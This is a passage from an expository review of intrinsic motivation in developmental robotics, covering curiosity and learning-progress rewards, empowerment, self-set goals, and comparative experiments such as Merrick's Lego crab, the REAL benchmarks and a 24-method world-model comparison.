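If the error falls from an expected 0.9 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. For static, the reward averages about 0. An estimate of the earlier error works better than a single measurement because one lucky or unlucky prediction can hide real learning. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, the reward is 0 only when the model has learned nothing. They report that, in tests without a physical robot, their agent explored more of a virtual maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents using rival methods.

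### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried their system on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds at a toy. One range of frequencies made the toy move at random, another made it stop, and a third made it jump to the robot. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy.

After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, since its distance from the toy was then always close to 0. Later it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy, where the distance depended on the robot's own wheel speeds. It mostly avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random. Over 100 runs, it learned the effect of wheel speed about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random, but the random robot was ahead for roughly the first 3,000 actions, while the curious robot was practising the easy sounds.

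They then put the AIBO dog on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite, hit or just look at. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch to bite. Three sensors told it whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe in most detail, its behaviour went through these stages:

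| Stage | What the robot mostly did |
|---|---|
| Start | Acted at random and very rarely bit or hit a toy |
| A | Moved its head |
| B | Bit in all directions |
| C | Bashed in all directions |
| D | Looked around one of the toys |
| E and F | Bit the toy that it could bite |
| G | Bashed the toy that it could hit |

A real run took hours, so the researchers built a software model of the play mat from several thousand of the robot's recorded actions and ran the experiment in it 200 times. The robot reached a period of repeated successful biting in every run and a period of repeated successful bashing in 78% of runs. In 34% of runs it followed the full sequence, first concentrating on looking, then biting and bashing in the wrong places before doing so in the right ones.

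Nobody rewarded the robot for biting a toy, so the experiment is good evidence that learning progress can lead to useful skills without a task. But the researchers also gave the robot ready-made movements for biting and bashing, marked the toys with easily detected tags, and let the toys come to rest before each new action. The order of the stages also follows the number of settings the robot had to control, which was two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. A robot with a different body would probably go through different stages, even with the same value system.

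The play mat had some noise, since people walking past could trigger the sensor for swinging objects. *Curiously Adaptive Growing Intelligent Neural Gas*, a student paper from Swarthmore College, describes a more literal television test, in which an AIBO faced a monitor showing three circles that each moved differently. Driven by learning progress, the robot watched the circles with predictable paths and ignored those whose paths it could not learn. The system still had some trouble with real sensor data.

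Roboticists still use the idea. The review *Physical AI* (2026) describes robots that choose their goals according to their learning progress, so that one skill can help them learn the next.

### A robot that runs out of things to predict

An error-seeking robot has the opposite problem in a world it can learn completely. In *An Emergent Framework for Self-Motivation in Developmental Robotics* (2004), Marshall, Blank and Meeden placed a simulated robot in the middle of a circular arena, where it could only turn on the spot while a second robot drove around the wall. The first robot's neural network predicted each camera image, and the system marked where the prediction was wrong. The robot received a reward of 1 when the centre of these errors moved towards the middle of its view and −1 when the centre moved away.

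Most of the errors came from the moving robot, so the stationary robot learned to follow it. Its tracking score rose from about 0.50 to 0.87 by the 44th trial, close to the 0.92 of a program hand-written for the task. A robot rewarded directly for keeping the other one in view learned faster, within 10 trials.

After about 60 trials, the tracking score began to fall, and it kept falling until the experiment ended at trial 2,000. By then the network could often predict the moving robot, which left fewer errors to follow. Marshall and colleagues say the robot appears to "lose interest", and suggest it would have turned to something else in a richer environment. The arena had little else in it, and the robot never went back to tracking the other robot.

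The robot learned to track partly because the designers chose to reward errors near the middle of its view. The decline in tracking was also partly built in, because when the network predicted an image perfectly, there was no error to centre and the system made the robot move at random. The experiment shows that a robot can learn a useful skill from its own prediction errors and then abandon it once it has mastered the prediction. To keep the robot tracking, a designer would need to add a value that doesn't fade as its predictions improve.

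### Curiosity-driven robots since 2025

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) compares robots with no curiosity, with curiosity about some of their senses, and with curiosity about all the inputs tested. In this study, curiosity mainly shortened training. The robots without it still reached a success rate of 80.8%, but they needed twice as much training as the fully curious ones.

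*Baby Sophia* (2025) describes a simulated infant robot that learns to touch its own body and watch its hands. The robot gets reward for new touches and new hand movements, but also for following its hands with its gaze, and the researchers had it train with one hand before two. The abstract credits the learning to "purely curiosity-based signals", which overstates the role of curiosity. As with the AIBO, much of what looks like spontaneous development depends on how the researchers set up the body, the rewards and the order of experience.

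Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, tested whether curiosity could help simulated robot arms learn to see. In their system, DySCOVER, one network compresses and reconstructs camera images, and another predicts how the compressed image will change after an action. The arm gets reward both for images that are hard to reconstruct and for movements whose results are hard to predict. Large movements tend to produce large errors, so DySCOVER compares each prediction error with the error expected in that situation:

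prediction reward = ln(actual error ÷ expected error), or 0 if that is negative

An error of 0.9 earns about 1.1 when the system expected 0.3, but nothing when it expected 0.9. After 10 million steps, Zarifis and colleagues measured how well each version could reconstruct 3,000 new images:

| What the arm was rewarded for | Reconstruction error (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 4.08 |
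| Images that are hard to reconstruct | 3.24 |
| Movements that are hard to predict | 3.12 |
| Both | 3.02 |
| Both, with prediction error relative to expectation | 2.77 |

The last version had 14.5% lower error than the arm rewarded only for hard-to-reconstruct images. This result supports seeking experiences that are unpredictable as well as unfamiliar.

DySCOVER's formula resembles the one from Hou and colleagues, but it rewards errors that are larger than expected, whereas theirs rewards errors that are smaller. The difference could matter when a robot watches television static. If the error on these random images alternates between 0.6 and 1.2 and the expected error is 0.9, DySCOVER's prediction reward alternates between 0 and about 0.29, so the static keeps producing a small reward. DySCOVER's reward for hard-to-reconstruct images has no correction for expected error, so static could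 remain attractive. The main experiment doesn't test this, because the arm was alone in the scene.

A drive for novelty can also trap an agent without randomness. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) reports that simulated agents driven by novelty could get stuck moving back and forth between a few states. Agents that combined curiosity with empowerment (influence over what they later sense) got benefits that neither motivation provided alone. The paper leaves tests on real robots to future work.

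## How does a robot come to set its own goals?

The robot dog on the play mat learned to bite a toy without ever having "toy in mouth" as a goal. It moved on once its predictions about biting stopped improving, and it kept no list of outcomes it could produce on request.

*Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning* (Baldassarre, 2019) describes a goal as a representation of a set of world states. When something reactivates the representation, the agent acts until the world is in one of those states. For the corridor robot, "touching the dock" covers every situation in which its bumper meets the dock, whatever the lighting or the time of day. With a goal like this, the robot can check whether an attempt succeeded, practise the same thing again, and use the skill months later when its battery is low. But it also needs a supply of possible goals and a way to choose among them, and a preference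 for novelty alone provides neither.

### Predicting better and doing better

Baldassarre adopts a distinction that Oudeyer and Kaplan drew in 2007 between knowledge-based and competence-based motivation. A knowledge-based value system measures how well the robot remembers or predicts what it senses, while a competence-based one measures how well it achieves its goals. Competence takes longer to check because the robot has to make a whole attempt. The two measures can give opposite results. For example, a robot that misses its dock in exactly the same way every time may predict the miss perfectly but have no competence at docking.

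Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Functions and mechanisms of intrinsic motivations*, suggest that animals use both knowledge-based motivation, which may help them discover what skills they could acquire, and competence-based motivation, which may help them decide which skill to train at a given time.

Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2013), in *Which is the best intrinsic motivation signal for learning multiple skills?*, tested the second half of this idea on a simulated arm with two joints. Two of the arm's eight target objects were easy to reach, two were hard, and four were out of reach, since a real learner also faces many tasks it can never do. Each object had its own small learning program, and a selector chose which program controlled the arm on each trial. The researchers changed only the signal that rewarded the selector.

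The most successful signal came from a predictor that knew nothing except which object the arm was about to try for. Before each trial it estimated the probability of success, P, and the selector then received

reward = 1 − P if the arm touched the object, and 0 if it did not

Suppose the predictor gives the arm a 30% chance of touching an object, and the arm touches it. The selector receives a reward of 0.7 and will tend to choose that object again. Once the arm succeeds nearly every time, the predicted chance of success, P, approaches 1 and the reward approaches 0, so the selector switches to another object. An object out of reach never produces a reward, however unpredictable the arm's movements towards it are.

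With this signal, the arm reached an average success rate of 95% on the four reachable objects after about 130,000 trials. A selector rewarded for errors in predicting the arm's next position had reached only 91% when the experiment ended at 400,000 trials, slightly below the 93% reached by a selector that chose at random. The error-rewarded selector kept returning to the unreachable objects because failed attempts to reach them still left the arm in positions that were hard to predict.

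The formula has a weakness that this test didn't expose. Suppose a goal depends on luck and succeeds half the time however much the robot practises. The predictor correctly settles on 0.5, and the selector keeps receiving an average reward of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, per trial. That could easily exceed the reward for a hard skill at which the robot still rarely succeeds. Santucci and colleagues also tried rewarding improvement in the predictor's errors, which avoids the problem, but this signal was noisier and took about 150,000 trials at its best setting. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots*, a 2014 overview, attributes the best result to signals that measure improvement in competence. This is slightly inaccurate, because the best-performing signal used the plain error in predicting success.

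A more basic limitation is that the researchers supplied all eight goals. Baldassarre acknowledges that competence-based motivation in general assumes goals already exist, so it can schedule a robot's practice but can't explain where the goals came from.

### Finding things to aim for

Baldassarre's review covers several ways for a robot to form goals without a person listing them:

| Method | How it works | What the corridor robot might do |
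|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Pick a point from a known range of outcomes | Choose a random spot on the floor plan and try to reach it |
| Marking | Save certain events as goals when they occur | Bump a switch, see the light come on, and save "light on" |
| Exploration | Vary an existing skill and keep any new outcome | Push a box slightly harder and save where it ends up |
| Imagination | Generate a picture of a possible outcome and try to produce it | Picture the box beside the dock and try to put it there |

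The simplest way for a robot to set its own goals is to sample them from the range of possible outcomes, but the designer must know that range in advance. This works for positions on a floor but fails for camera images, because almost every possible combination of pixels is something the robot could never bring about.

To mark goals, a robot needs a rule for what to save. In some designs, it saves bottlenecks, such as doorways, which it passes through on the way to many other places. In others, it saves a change in the world when the change is new and follows the robot's own action. Novelty then signals something the robot might learn to do at will, which is the role Mirolli and Baldassarre propose for it.

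A method called Hindsight Experience Replay derives goals from failed attempts. If the robot tries to push a box into a corner but leaves it against the wall, the method treats the attempt as a success at the goal "box against the wall". A robot that misses its target most of the time can still learn a lot this way.

Each of these rules reflects the designer's choice of what is worth aiming for, and the best choice varies. Baldassarre describes a study that used a genetic algorithm, a form of simulated evolution, to search for the most useful set of goals. The best set depended on how much time the agent would later have to solve its tasks and on the physical regularities of its world. In 2019 he judged that no known method had solved the problem of goal formation, and that most had not yet been shown to work with larger sets of goals or in more varied settings.

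### Empowerment

One candidate for a general rule is to seek empowerment, which is the agent's influence over what it will later sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the concept in 2005. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate it with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is better to be prepared.

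In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states that the agent can reach. Take a robot on a grid that can stay put or move one cell north, south, east or west, and that senses only its own position:

| Position | Cells it can reach in one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits |
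| In a dead end | 2 | 1 bit |

When actions have uncertain results, counting cells is no longer enough, and the definition becomes

empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between actions and later sensor states

Mutual information measures how much the sensor reading reveals about which action the robot took. "Largest possible" means the maximum over all the probabilities with which the robot could choose its actions. If the floor is so slippery that every command sends the robot to one of the same five cells at random, its empowerment is 0 even though it can reach all five, because its final position reveals nothing about the command. For the same reason, a television that changes its picture regardless of what the robot does adds nothing to the robot's empowerment.

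*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses a simple method to turn these values into behaviour. The agent computes the empowerment of each cell it could move to next and moves to the cell with the highest value, breaking ties at random. A robot in a corner would therefore move out along a wall and then onto the open floor. With a one-step horizon, it would then have no preference among open-floor cells, because each has an empowerment of 2.32 bits.

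Looking further ahead gives more detail. In a 10-by-10 maze that Salge and colleagues describe, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits, or 11 reachable cells, to 5.52 bits, or 46 cells. The cells with the highest empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to all the others, so a five-step calculation picked out places that were central to the whole maze. Salge and colleagues warn that this can't hold in general, since the world may be quite different just beyond the steps considered.

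Empowerment also depends on the robot's sensors. When the grid contained a box that the agent could push and sense, empowerment was higher near the box, because different routes left the box in different places. When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same at every position. An immovable box lowered empowerment nearby by blocking the agent's way.

Empowerment suits a robot that should keep its options open, but it gives the corridor robot a poor reason to charge. If the dock is in a dead end, an empowerment-seeking robot will normally avoid it. A flat battery would reduce the robot's empowerment to 0, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death. But a robot that looks five steps ahead will notice the danger only five steps before it stops, by which time the dock may be 10 steps away.

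A longer horizon takes more computation. With five actions there are 5ⁿ sequences of n steps, which is 3,125 for five steps and almost 9.8 million for 10. In a noisy world, the computer also has to find the best mix of those sequences by repeated approximation. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) calls the standard algorithm unsuitable for use on a robot in operation and proposes a faster one. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) still describes true empowerment as an ideal that researchers usually have to approximate. A horizon can also be too long. With 100 steps, the agent could reach any cell of the maze from any other, so every cell would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one.

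Most of this work assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen, which can raise the score but never lower it. It applies the measure to a person acting alongside a robot and keeps the result in total bits, so that one can compare it with log₂ N, the information needed to pick out one of N goals (3 bits for eight goals).

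Baldassarre notes that a designer can use highly empowered states as targets for a robot to learn to reach. On its own, this method would give the corridor robot much the same goal every day, the best-connected junction in the building. Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a complement to curiosity because it isn't designed for exploration, but for ranking places once the agent knows how its world works.

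### Extracting goals from rewards

In the designs so far, a robot gets a goal and then receives reward for achieving it. Rolf and Asada (2014) reverse this order in *Where do goals come from?*. Weng and colleagues had called for robots that begin without a task, and Rolf and Asada ask how such a robot could arrive at one. They propose that goals are summaries of rewards. A robot that has received many rewards can look for a simple pattern in them of the form "reward is high when the result of my action matches this".

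One definition of a goal is a set of world states, all equally good for the agent's purposes, that the agent wants to achieve in a certain situation through its own action. This excludes a sunny day, because no action can bring it about, and "more reward", because the agent could never finish achieving it.

Their method, Latent Goal Analysis, rewrites the reward for taking an action in some context as

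reward = −(distance between goal and outcome)² + a term for the context + a term for the action

One learned function turns the context into a goal, and another turns the action into an outcome. Both results are points in the same space, so the robot can compare them. The two extra terms account for effects that don't depend on how well the outcome matches the goal, such as an action being tiring in every context.

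Suppose a lamp appears on the corridor robot's left or right, and the robot turns left or right. It receives a reward of 1 for turning towards the lamp and −1 for turning away, but nobody has told it that the lamp is a target. The method can place the goals for "lamp on the left" and "lamp on the right" at −0.71 and 0.71 on a line, and the outcomes of turning left and right at the same two points. Turning towards the lamp then gives a distance of 0 between outcome and goal, and turning away gives a distance of about 1.41, whose square is 2. The formula subtracts the squared distance from extra terms that add up to 1, which gives the observed rewards of 1 and −1. The robot now has a goal for each lamp position and a measure of how far it missed.

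For a larger problem, the program first fits a model of the reward. It then applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to the part of the model in which context and action interact, to find the few dimensions that matter most. The same procedure works on a value function, so a robot that has learned to predict future reward can also extract goals from those predictions.

Rolf and Asada prove that this rewriting is possible for essentially any reward function. The result is of limited significance because infinitely many rewritings fit the same rewards. In the lamp example, the goals could be −1 and 1 and the outcomes −0.5 and 0.5. With extra terms adding up to 1.25, the rewards stay the same, but no action reaches a goal. Rolf and Asada choose the version with the smallest extra terms, which is the sensible one here. Still, almost any rewarded system has "goals" in this sense,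 so the important question is whether they are useful to it.

The first of two tests used records of about 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page, where the action was choosing one of 49 news teasers and the reward was a click. With goals in a five-dimensional space, the method would have earned an estimated 2.25 times as many clicks as random choice, while a standard method needed eight dimensions to reach 2.15 times. The goals added fairly little, however, because the method reached 2.06 times with no goal dimensions, by favouring popular articles.

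The second test is closer to developmental robotics. A simulated arm with three joints received reward based on how much the most striking region of its camera image stood out. Over a million steps, the learned goal came to represent the position of an object in the scene, and the learned outcome the position of the arm's own hand. The arm used both to teach itself to reach, and eventually touched the object on every attempt.

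The researchers call the reward "task-unspecific", and it isn't defined in terms of reaching. But the image was most striking when the hand and the object were close together, so the reward favoured reaching before the robot extracted any goal. The researchers also gave the learning program the coordinates of the object and the hand, mixed with irrelevant numbers, so it didn't have to find them in the image. The experiment shows how a robot could come to represent what its value system already favours, and a different reward would have led to different goals.

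### Practising self-set goals

Gaven and colleagues, whose system is described below, call agents that set their own goals "autotelic", in line with a survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues. Such an agent picks a goal, attempts it, and checks whether it succeeded. It uses the result to improve the skill and update its estimate of how good it is at that goal, then picks again.

The check usually gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) points out that models of competence-based motivation tend to assume that a reward function can define every goal. This assumption is easy to accept for "touch the dock" but harder to accept for "do something interesting with this box", because someone first has to decide what counts as interesting.

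To pick its next goal, the agent can use learning progress, here meaning the change in its success rate. Suppose the corridor robot has four goals, acts on learning progress 80% of the time and picks at random otherwise:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Size of change | Chance of being next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch the dock | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 5% |
| Push the door open | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 65% |
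| Move the box to the corner | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 25% |
| Touch the ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

The robot mostly practises with the door, where it is improving fastest. It also goes back to the box, because the rule uses the size of the change, so forgetting counts as well as progress. The random choices keep the robot from giving up on a goal for good, so if someone leaves a ladder in the corridor, it will eventually discover that it can reach the ceiling.

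This loop is slow on physical robots. At 10 seconds per attempt, the 130,000 trials of Santucci and colleagues would take a real arm about 15 days without a break. *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications*, a 2023 review, reports that only a few methods had run on real robots, mainly because the methods need so much practice, and that some of those few had the robot explore by moving at random. However, the 2014 overview describes a Katana robot arm, both simulated and real, that set its own goals in a world of blocks according to how confident it was in its predictions. Gaven and colleagues also cite later work in which physical robots learned to use tools within a few dozen hours.

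### Goals in words

Describing goals in ordinary language gives an agent far more of them than it could list as positions or images, but it also makes success rates hard to track. With 10,000 goals, testing each one 20 times would take 200,000 attempts before the agent had practised anything. If the agent updates the success rate only for the goal it has just attempted, it doesn't account for how learning to push a red box also helps it push a blue one. Designers have often sorted goals into groups by hand, but differences between goals in the same group can then go unnoticed, and any learning that carries over from one group to another is left out.

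*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) uses a language model to make these estimates. The agent is also a language model, and it learns by trial and error in a text-based world called Little-Zoo. A second copy of the model reads a goal and passes its internal representation of the goal to a small network, which outputs the probability that the agent will succeed. The system trains this estimator on the agent's recent successes and failures. Because the model represents similar goals in similar ways, a result on one goal also changes the estimates for related goals.

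The system keeps older versions of the estimator and computes

learning progress = |estimated success now − estimated success earlier|

It then picks goals in proportion to this number, as in the table above. At first it makes every choice at random, but the share of random choices falls to 20% during training.

Gaven and colleagues report that this was the only method they tested that let the agent master every goal in Little-Zoo without expert-defined groups, and that it did about as well as a version that had them. It also adapted faster when they introduced new goals during training. Its estimates were poor when they kept the language model fixed, which suggests that the model had to learn from the agent's own record and couldn't rely on general knowledge of language. But they designed Little-Zoo with hidden families of related goals, which suits an estimator that generalises by meaning.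 "Pick up the sponge" might be easy for a real gripper and "pick up the wet soap" very hard, although the two sentences are similar.

The researchers, not the language model, supply the goals and values in MAGELLAN. They provide the set of goals and the test for success, and they decided that a change in the agent's competence at a goal makes it worth practising. The language model only estimates the size of that change. If two different language models both estimated it accurately, they would send the agent to the same goals.

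A language model that proposes goals has more influence, even if learning progress still decides among them. An agent that receives only suggestions about cleaning will become good at cleaning. OMNI, a system by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, also gives the model a part in valuing tasks, by combining learning progress with the model's judgement of which tasks people would find interesting. Two models that judge interest differently could then send the same agent to different tasks, even if both had the same accurate measurements of its learning progress. Those judgements come largely from the human writing in a model's training data, so some of the agent's values in this system come from the model and, indirectly, from the people who wrote that text.

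## Which value system does best when they are compared?

No value system has done best on every robot body and every task. Researchers tested most of the designs described so far in their own ways, which makes the results hard to compare. For example, Santucci and colleagues counted how often a simulated arm reached its targets, while Oudeyer and colleagues studied the order in which a robot dog took up its activities.

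In 2010, Merrick wrote that value systems were hard to compare because researchers had built them on different architectures, connected them to different ways of choosing actions, and judged the robots by different measures. In her own experiment, she ran four value systems on the same robot with the same learning program and measures.

### Four value systems on a Lego crab

The robot was a Lego Mindstorms model that looked roughly like a crab. One motor moved the legs on its left side and another moved those on its right. The robot could run each motor forwards or backwards or stop it, and it sensed the rotation of both motors as well as its own tilt and acceleration. A clustering program grouped similar sensor readings into states, and Q-learning chose the actions. Merrick changed only the source of the reward:

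| Value system | What determined the reward |
|---|---|
| Novelty | How unfamiliar the state was, or how long ago the robot had last met it |
| Interest | How close the state was to moderate novelty |
| Competence | Whether the robot kept repeating the state while its reward estimates were still improving |
| Random | A random number between −1 and 1 |

"Competence" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section. It means the crab's ability to predict its own future reward, because the crab had no goals to succeed at.

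Interest subtracts a penalty for too much novelty from a bonus for enough novelty:

interest = bonus − penalty

Both terms follow S-shaped curves. Suppose the bonus rises steeply from 0 to 1 around a novelty of 0.3, and the penalty does the same around 0.7. A state with a novelty of 0.5 might then have an interest of about 0.76, while completely familiar and completely new states would both have about 0.05. Merrick also added an aversion to overly familiar states, which gives them the lowest interest.

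Merrick ran each value system five times for 4,000 steps, or about 30 minutes. Her main measure was the behaviour cycle, a sequence of postures that the robot repeats in full at least once. Stability is the share of time the robot spends in such cycles. If the crab raises and lowers one leg for 30 steps and then does nothing repetitive for 70, its stability is 0.3. She also measured how much the robot had explored by counting the states that the clustering program had created.

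### What the crab learned

All three motivations produced significantly more stable behaviour than random rewards. Random rewards are a weak baseline, because they give a robot no lasting reason to repeat anything. The motivated robots still spent more than half their time outside any cycle. Merrick found no statistical difference among the three motivations in stability or in the number of different cycles the robots learned.

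Competence-seeking robots repeated a cycle of actions for a long time and tended not to return to it, whereas novelty-seekers and interest-seekers used a cycle briefly and returned to it up to three times. The most common cycle was three actions long for novelty-seekers and two for the other motivated robots. Robots given random rewards most often repeated a single action, which usually meant holding a posture. Interest-seekers produced a few cycles of up to 106 postures, but these had no clear function.

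The crabs mostly learned to lift and lower their legs, and none learned to walk. A simpler Lego robot, the "Ant", had learned a walking cycle of ten postures in an earlier experiment. One motor drove all of its legs, so it didn't have to coordinate two sides. It also used a variant of competence-seeking in which every action started with an estimate of 1. Each action then turned out worse than expected, which drove the robot to try the others. The Ant received a negative reward for keeping the same posture, which pushed it to move.

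On the crab, the same variant led to about 600 states, compared with about 300 for each of the three main motivations, and behaviour was very unstable early in the run. The value system therefore worked poorly on a body only slightly more complicated than the one it had worked well on.

When Merrick removed the aversion to what was too familiar, the interest-seeking crab robot never moved. It always took the action with the highest estimated value. Every untried action had an estimate of 0, while staying still had a positive one because the starting posture remained slightly interesting. With an interest of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the estimate for staying still would settle at 0.05 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 0.5.

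The motionless crab also had very high stability, because holding one posture counts as a cycle of length one. A ranking by stability alone would have put it near the top. Merrick therefore recommends considering stability together with the number and length of the cycles.

### Is novelty as good as interest on a noisy robot?

Robot designers often prefer interest to novelty because random sensor noise can attract a robot that seeks novelty. Merrick concludes that novelty was "at least as effective" as interest on her robot, even with high sensor noise. She suggests that random readings don't recur consistently enough for Q-learning to reinforce the actions that led to them.

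Merrick's explanation is plausible, but five runs are too few to show that two value systems perform equally well. If interest-seekers really had an average stability of 0.4 and novelty-seekers 0.3, and individual runs typically varied by 0.1, a standard test with five runs of each would miss the difference about 70% of the time. Her results rule out a very large stability advantage for interest-seekers, but not a moderate one.

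The experiment also had no low-noise condition. The clustering program treats similar readings as the same state, so it probably removed much of the noise before the value system could respond to it. Merrick's explanation covers only noise that the robot can't seek out, so it doesn't apply to a noisy television that the robot can turn towards.

More recent evidence from software agents suggests the opposite. Hou and colleagues found that existing methods got worse in noisy environments, while their own measure of learning progress continued to perform well. The crab result is best read as a finding about a small robot with mild, scattered noise.

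### Making a comparison fair

Merrick used the same body and learner for each value system, which removes two sources of bias. But a shared learner can still suit one value system better than another. The interest-seeking crab froze in its starting posture partly because its learner never chose an action at random. Occasional random actions would at least have moved it out of that posture.

Choosing a measure is harder because different measures favour different value systems. Measuring stability favours a robot that repeats its behaviour, which Merrick's competence signal rewards directly and her novelty signal discourages. Counting states favours a robot that varies its behaviour. A robot that seeks empowerment would presumably do best if empowerment were the measure.

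Baldassarre explains why intrinsic motivations are particularly hard to measure. Hunger helps an animal almost at once by leading it to eat. Curiosity helps only later, when the animal uses what it has learned to get something else. He therefore describes a two-phase test in which a robot first explores with no task, and researchers then give it tasks it didn't know about while exploring. The corridor robot, for example, could roam for a week and then have to deliver parcels. The number of parcels delivered would be a fair score for any value system, provided no designer had chosen a system with parcels in mind.

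### The REAL competitions

The Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning (REAL) competition turned this two-phase test into a benchmark with a simulated arm. The first edition ran online for six months, attracted 75 subscribers and six finalists, and proved very hard (Cartoni, Mannella and colleagues, 2020, *REAL-2019*). AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019* listing shows graded entries from four teams, with scores between 0.216 and 0.235. These scores may not be comparable with later ones because the organisers planned to improve the benchmark for the next edition. The third edition kept the two phases (Baldassarre, Montella and colleagues, 2021, *REAL 2021*).

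Cartoni, Montella and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed results in *REAL-X*. Their robot arm stands at a table with a shelf, and a camera looks down on up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. In the first phase, the robot has almost 21 hours of simulated time to act freely. It receives no rewards or goals, and nobody puts the objects back when it knocks them away. In the second phase, it sees 50 pictures of target arrangements, one at a time, and has 50 seconds to reproduce each.

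An object exactly on target scores 1, and the score halves with every 5 cm of error. An object 10 cm away therefore scores 0.25, and one 20 cm away scores about 0.06.

Cartoni and colleagues compared robots that explored at random with robots that valued causing a change. The second kind used a neural network to predict whether an action would alter the scene. Before each move, it checked up to 1,000 random actions and carried out the first one that the network predicted would do so. In the second phase, both kinds planned their moves from what they had recorded in the first phase.

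These are their average scores over 30 repetitions with one object and camera images as input:

| Robot | Ready-made pushing movement | Direct control of the joints |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions in the test itself | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| Random exploration, then planning | 0.222 | 0.139 |
| Change-seeking exploration, then planning | 0.234 | 0.149 |

Planning with recorded experience made a large difference, but the value system made very little. The gains of 0.012 and 0.010 are only 1.4 and 1.1 times their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance.

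This is surprising because the value signal did what its designers intended. Robots that explored at random hit the object in about one action in six, while the change-seeking robots eventually hit it in about half. But the randomly exploring robot's scores had started to level off after about 8,000 actions, so it needed new kinds of action rather than more of the same pushes. For example, it never found an action that would put an object on the shelf. A change-seeking value rewards a push across the table equally, however often the robot has repeated it.

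The ready-made pushing movement also couldn't place anything on the shelf, so half of the 50 goals were out of reach. If those goals scored zero, an overall score of 0.234 means an average of about 0.47 on the rest, which a robot would get by leaving every object about 5.5 cm from its target. With two objects, the planning robot that explored at random scored 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions.

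Cartoni and colleagues note that finding useful actions up to three times faster would still help a physical robot, because each attempt takes time. They also describe their robots as the first to score above chance on the benchmark. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2019 entries unless the earlier scoring was more lenient.

### Twenty-four motivations with one learner

REAL-X tested only one intrinsic motivation. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several earlier works that classified such motivations without testing them in a common framework, and experiments that left out methods for learning skills.

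*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) fills much of this gap by comparing 24 intrinsic motivations. Every agent used a version of Dreamer, a system that learns a world model. This is a network that predicts what will happen after an action, and the agent can use its predictions to practise in imagination. In the first phase, each motivation influenced the world model only through the experience it led the agent to collect. The researchers then tested how useful the model was for tasks in simulated body control, a simulated kitchen and Craftax, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools.

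The comparison covered three families of motivation. Curiosity rewards prediction errors, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy rewards reaching rarely visited states, even predictable ones. Competency, which includes empowerment, rewards behaviour whose results can be reliably told apart.

Curiosity methods did best overall. On a scale where 100 means ranking first in all six settings, the best four curiosity methods averaged about 83, compared with 65 for entropy and 53 for competency. This comparison somewhat favours the larger families, because it includes only the best four of nine curiosity methods and the best four of eleven competency methods, but all four entropy methods.

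Results also depended heavily on the task. In body control tasks with direct readings from the joints, many agents matched an agent trained on the task, without practicing for the task themselves. In Craftax, the best agent reached 51% of the task-trained agent's performance, and many entropy and competency methods did no better than random exploration.

After the agents practised Craftax for another 500,000 steps, the best one scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best agent used a method called Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty relative to recent experience by novelty relative to the agent's whole life.

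This comparison leaves out the 5 million steps of free exploration that came first. For a single task, exploring and then practising takes 5.5 million steps, more than the 3.1 million needed from scratch. If exploration helped equally with a second task, the totals would be 6 million steps with exploration and 6.2 million without. Curiosity would therefore start to save steps at about the second task, so it suits a developmental robot, which has many tasks to learn, better than a robot built for one task, such as a welding arm.

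Keller and colleagues also averaged the benefit of exploration over nine settings, as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task. Seven of the methods show how much the details matter:

| Method | Family | What earns reward | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | Distance from remembered states | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | Recent novelty × lifelong novelty | 23.8% |
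| Random network distillation | Curiosity | Errors in predicting a fixed random network | 20.1% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | Disagreement among several predictors | 19.8% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | Errors in predicting the next state | 17.7% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) | Curiosity | The same, using specially learned features | 12.8% |
| Variant of APT | Entropy | Distance from remembered states | −1.7% |

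The methods with the highest and lowest figures value much the same thing. The 27.5-percentage-point gap between them comes from how they represent states and choose the memories to compare them with. So a builder who picks the best value but implements it badly can do worse than one who picks the second-best value. The more elaborate methods were not reliably better, since plain prediction error beat ICM.

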